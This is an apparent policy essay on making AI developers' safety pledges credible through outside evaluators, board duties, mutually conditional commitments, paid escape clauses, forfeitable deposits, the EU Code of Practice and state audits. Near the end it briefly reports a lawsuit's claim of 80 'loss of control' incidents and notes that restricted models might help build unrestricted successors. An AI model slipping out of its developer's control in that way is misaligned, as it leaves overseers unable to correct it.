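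Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that explaining what was driving the acceleration would help others go faster too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a serious reason, though it also suits a company with competitors. He also said the assessment was separate from the September pledge, so the assessment shows what deep access can achieve but isn't evidence that Anthropic has kept the pledge.

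One solution is to let a regulator or a second evaluator read the full report. The public would see the conclusion, and someone with no stake in the first evaluator's reputation could check the reasoning. The company would have to trust one more organisation with its secrets, but far fewer people would see them than if it published them.

Discovering drift changes little if nobody has to respond to it. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

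### Giving the board something to do

The National Law Review points out that the White House Accord's board committee moves safety from the technology department to directors who oversee management. But those directors also answer for the company's profits, and the Accord lets them decide how to respond.

A stronger duty would give the committee 30 days to fix the problem, suspend the work or publish its reasons for doing neither. Ignoring a report would then leave a record with the directors' names on it.

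Under company law, such a record can expose directors to lawsuits. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who make no good-faith effort to oversee a central risk. In 2019 its supreme court let a case proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, after contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. These cases are hard to win, though, and they protect shareholders' interests, so a director who lets a profitable but dangerous model go ahead may have little to fear until something goes wrong.

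### Promises that depend on a rival's promise

Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause partly because less careful companies might carry on. A conditional commitment addresses this concern because it requires a company to hold back only if others do too. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the everyday example of a driver who will make room for another only if the other commits to moving on and not staying in the lane.

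Suppose two companies each publish offers to delay a model that reaches a certain threshold.

| Company | Smaller offer | Larger offer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Delay 2 months if B delays at least 1 | Delay 4 months if B delays at least 3 |
| B | Delay 1 month if A delays at least 2 | Delay 3 months if A delays at least 4 |

The largest delays that satisfy both companies' conditions are four months for A and three for B, so those become their obligations. If B withdraws its larger offer, the obligations fall to two months for A and one for B. If B withdraws both offers, A has no obligation to delay. A never has to delay alone, and it can't use B's conduct as an excuse while B is meeting its own obligation.

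Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)*, describe a general version of this for governments. Each party i publishes a function cᵢ, which gives the least it will do for any combination of actions by the others. The mechanism then finds the largest set of actions a* for which

aᵢ* ≤ cᵢ(a₋ᵢ*) for every party i

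where a₋ᵢ* means the actions of everyone except i. The functions can never fall as the others do more, which guarantees that one largest set exists. Each country could pass its own law containing its offer, and the duties would begin as soon as the laws matched, without a treaty. The idea comes from an agreement among US states to award their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote once enough states have joined.

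In Heitzig and colleagues' example, country A offers to cut one unit of emissions for every two units cut worldwide, up to 10. Countries B, C and D each offer to cut 8 units if the world total is at least 30. When all four offers are in force as laws, the total is 34. The table also shows what would happen if D repealed its law.

| Situation | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four laws in force | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 34 |
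| D repeals its law | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D repeals, but B and C had also offered 5 if the total is at least 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 20 |

Without D, the other three could reach at most 26, which releases B and C from their commitments. A then has nothing to match, and the agreement collapses because one member left. Smaller fallback offers prevent this. Heitzig and colleagues recommend smooth functions for a similar reason, because everyone's obligations then change only a little when one country lowers its offer.

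In theory, parties that use this mechanism well will reach an outcome where no party can do better without another doing worse. In simulations of a simple version, learning programs did better than without negotiation but fell short of that outcome. The simulations also assumed full compliance. A conditional commitment reduces what a party gives up by keeping its promise, but the party can still break it in secret and benefit from the others' restraint until they find out. Heitzig and colleagues accept that monitoring and sanctions may be necessary.

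They also note that countries already acting without conditions have less left to offer. A developer with strong safeguards would be in the same position, and might regret having moved first.

An agreement among AI companies to delay releases could also break competition law, so a government might have to approve it. Some duties, such as protecting models from theft, should stay unconditional because they reduce danger whatever rivals do.

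### Paying to be excused

A promise with no exceptions may break the first time it becomes very hard to keep. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) studied trade agreements whose members face unpredictable political pressure at home. They found that escape clauses, which let a member suspend its duties for a while and then return, make agreements easier to reach and more durable, provided that using one requires some sacrifice. If it requires none, members will use the clause all the time, and if it requires too much, they will break the agreement instead.

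Suppose keeping a promise costs a party 1 in an ordinary year and 8 in a bad one, and each year has a one-in-ten chance of being bad. An open breach costs it 5 and ends the agreement. The party will break its promise in the first bad year, because 5 is less than 8, and the chance of at least one bad year in ten is 65%. Now let the party pay a fee of 3 to suspend its duty for a year. It complies in ordinary years, because 1 is less than 3, and pays the fee in bad ones, because 3 is less than 5, so the agreement survives. Any fee between 1 and 5 would work.

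Anthropic's 2024 policy and OpenAI's framework include exceptions that let a developer loosen its commitments when rivals are careless, with almost nothing required in return. The exceptions could instead require the developer to show its evidence to an evaluator, accept additional inspections and pay into a fund for safety research. Each exception would expire after 60 days unless the developer applied again.

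Whether a commitment should allow paid exceptions depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. A fee can discourage a company from exaggerating its difficulties, but it doesn't make a dangerous model safe. For the highest threshold, where a mistake could kill very large numbers of people, a commitment with a paid exception may be worse than one with no exceptions, even if fewer companies would agree to the stricter version.

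### Signals, deposits and closed options

A company can also put something at stake when it makes the promise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They distinguish four kinds of costly signal, and each has an equivalent for a company with a safety threshold.

| Kind of cost | When the company pays | Example | Does it make breaking the promise less attractive later? |
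|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | Its leaders stake their reputations on the promise | Yes, if the loss is large enough |
| Sunk cost | Immediately, whatever it does later | It spends money on a safety campaign | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | It signs a long contract for outside testing | No, though the testing may expose a breach |
| Reducible cost | Immediately, but it recovers the cost by complying | It pays a deposit | Yes, if the deposit is large enough |

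Sunk costs are weak evidence that a party will keep its commitments when it could gain a lot by cheating. An untrustworthy party may gain even more from being trusted than an honest one, so it will be willing to spend just as much. AI companies' spending on safeguards is a partial exception, because having safeguards in place makes it cheaper to comply later.

A forfeitable deposit changes the choice when the time comes to perform. In the example of the promise to halt, stopping costs 3 and a breach costs 1. If the company forfeits a deposit D with probability p when it breaks the promise, it will stop if

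1 + pD > 3

With a 50% chance of forfeiture, the deposit must exceed 4. If an evaluator raised that chance to 80%, the deposit would only need to exceed 2.5.

Patell and Guest identify three difficulties with holding assets in escrow, which means leaving them with a third party:

- If the owner gets the assets back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and break its promise the next day.
- A sum large enough to matter may be politically unacceptable, and powerful AI could make even a large sum trivial to its owner.
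- A very powerful state might take the assets back by force.

Patell and Guest suggest placing computer chips in another country while their American owners continue to use them remotely. The host country could seize the chips after a breach. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept anything like this today.

A company is easier to hold to a deposit than a state is, because a company can't overrule a court or a trustee by force. The deposit could rise with the company's revenue, and the trustee should hold it until the threshold no longer applies. A forfeited deposit should not go to a rival or to the evaluator, since either would then profit from a finding of breach.

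A commitment is stronger if it removes an option than if it only discourages it. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. One version would remove dangerous abilities from AI systems, and another would make systems refuse to use them. But developers can't yet make refusals reliable, outsiders would struggle to confirm that no unrestricted system existed, and a restricted model might help build an unrestricted successor. More simply, a company could give a trustee one of two digital keys needed to release a model, though it could still train the model and use it internally.

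### Benefits that lapse

Instead of paying a deposit, a company could risk losing a valuable benefit of membership. In the three-choice model, membership affects compliance only if a breach can end it. Government contracts, access to publicly owned computers or a faster approval procedure could lapse automatically when an evaluator confirms a breach. It matters that the lapse is automatic because officials who depend on a company's models may not want to punish it, just as EU finance ministers were reluctant to punish one another.

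The benefit has to be one that can be withdrawn without much harm to the public. Cutting off warnings about hackers would hurt a company that had broken its promise, but it would also make the company's models easier to steal. Commercial benefits are therefore a better choice than help with security. A new government could also stop valuing the commitment, as happened to the American banks in the climate alliance.

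### What the EU has added

The European Union combines many of these devices with a law. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of general-purpose AI can meet their duties under the AI Act. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission listed 26 signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list.

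| Device | In the Code's safety chapter or the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Each company defines measurable levels of risk and says which are acceptable |
| Dated review | At least once every 12 months |
| Change log | How and why the company changed its framework, with a date and version number |
| Notice | The Commission's AI Office receives a new version within five business days; no waiting period before a weakening |
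| Outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator |
| Incident reports | Within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and up to 15 for other serious harm |
| Loss after a breach | Fines under the Act, and possible restriction or withdrawal of the model |

The Code is more demanding than the Seoul commitments, although companies still choose much of what their own thresholds contain. A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses must show this some other way and can expect more questions. Breaking the Code is not itself an offence, but it may leave a company unable to show that it has obeyed the Act.

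Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, and order a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the EU market. If a developer offers safeguards during talks about a serious risk, the Commission can make that offer binding. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty without a new law, just when the company would most like to stay free to change its plans.

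The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. If a halt would cost that company €1 billion, even this fine would deter a breach only if the chance of being fined were above two-thirds. Withdrawal from the EU market could cost the company much more than the fine.

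The Commission can impose these fines itself, whereas enforcement of the euro's deficit rules long depended on a vote by ministers whose own countries might later face penalties. It may still hesitate, since most of the companies are American and the US government could retaliate with trade measures. Its binding requests of August 2026, over missing summaries of training data, are weak evidence of how it would treat a company that ignored a safety threshold.

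### Audits under state law

American states could make outside audits compulsory for any developer that does business in them. A California bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2026, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The milder law that California passed a year later requires large developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess severe risks, but not to commission an audit. A developer that promises an audit in its framework can be fined for breaking that promise, which gives it a reason to promise less.

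States can also act under other laws. According to ITPro, California alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Such a lawsuit can follow a disaster, but a company can't predict its outcome well enough for it to work like a fixed penalty.

### Refusal, capture and repeal

Strict terms keep some companies out. Meta's refusal to sign the Code and xAI's partial signature fit the enforcement view, and a deposit or a compulsory pause would probably drive away more. But Meta must obey the AI Act whether or not it signs. Where no such law exists, a small group could begin with strict terms and reserve some benefits for members, which may achieve more than a weak agreement that everyone signs.

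The worry about captured evaluators is better supported. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR takes no payment and relies on donations, but receives model access and computing credits from the companies. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be tactful if it wants to be invited back. thezvi also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI has introduced conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for assessors, which should help in such cases.

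According to Clubic, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for a regulator, and the bank can't replace them with friendlier ones.

There is good evidence that the way companies choose and pay auditors affects what those auditors report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where each plant normally hired and paid its own pollution auditor. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants cut their pollution. AI evaluations require rarer skills, so random assignment from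 a large pool isn't possible yet, but central payment and repeat checks are possible even with a handful of evaluators.

Laws can also change. The federal compute reporting duty is already gone, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But a company that sells worldwide would be free of all its duties only if several governments dropped them. A deposit or an evaluator's contract can also outlast a change of government, because it doesn't depend on officials wanting to enforce it. These measures can't make a promise permanent, but a threshold may need to last only until developers have the safeguards it calls for.

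### One promise with several devices

Suppose a company promises that once AI has doubled its rate of progress, it will protect its models to a stated security standard and will not start a larger training run until an evaluator confirms that it meets the standard. The company could add terms like these.

| Term | What the company agrees to | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The threshold counts as reached when the upper end of the evaluator's 95% interval is at least 2, using named tests and a fixed baseline | Less to gain by disputing the result |
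| Review and notice | A review every six months, a list of all changes, and six months' notice of any weakening, including of this term | Less to gain by a late rewrite |
| Evaluator | A central fund pays the evaluator, who reports to the board and a regulator within 14 days | Higher chance of discovery |
| Board | A committee acts within 30 days or publishes its reasons | Greater loss for directors who ignore a finding |
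| Condition | The security duty always applies; the pause on larger runs applies while named rivals keep a matching promise | Lower cost of compliance |
| Escape | One 60-day suspension of the pause, for a fee and with the evaluator's agreement | Lower cost in an unusually bad year |
| Deposit | A trustee holds a share of revenue and forfeits it after a confirmed breach | Greater loss after a breach |

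In the example of the promise to halt, stopping costs the company 3 if it stops alone and, say, 2 if its rivals stop too. A breach costs it 1 in bad publicity, plus a deposit of 2 if someone confirms the breach. The chance of confirmation is 30% without an embedded evaluator and 80% with one.

| Terms in force | Cost of stopping | Expected cost of a breach | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
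| None | 3 | 1 | Carries on |
| Condition | 2 | 1 | Carries on |
| Condition and deposit | 2 | 1.6 | Carries on |
| Deposit and evaluator | 3 | 2.6 | Carries on |
| Condition, deposit and evaluator | 2 | 2.6 | Stops |

All three terms are necessary here. If the rivals withdraw, the company may resume larger runs, but it must still protect its models to the promised standard.

The arrangement would fail if reaching the next model first became much more valuable. If that raised the cost of stopping from 2 to 6, the deposit would have to exceed 6.25, more than three times its original size. A share of revenue might not grow that fast, because the company's expected profits could rise years before its sales did. A regulator that could keep the model off the market would then be a stronger deterrent than the deposit, since the company would lose much of what it hoped to gain by carrying on.
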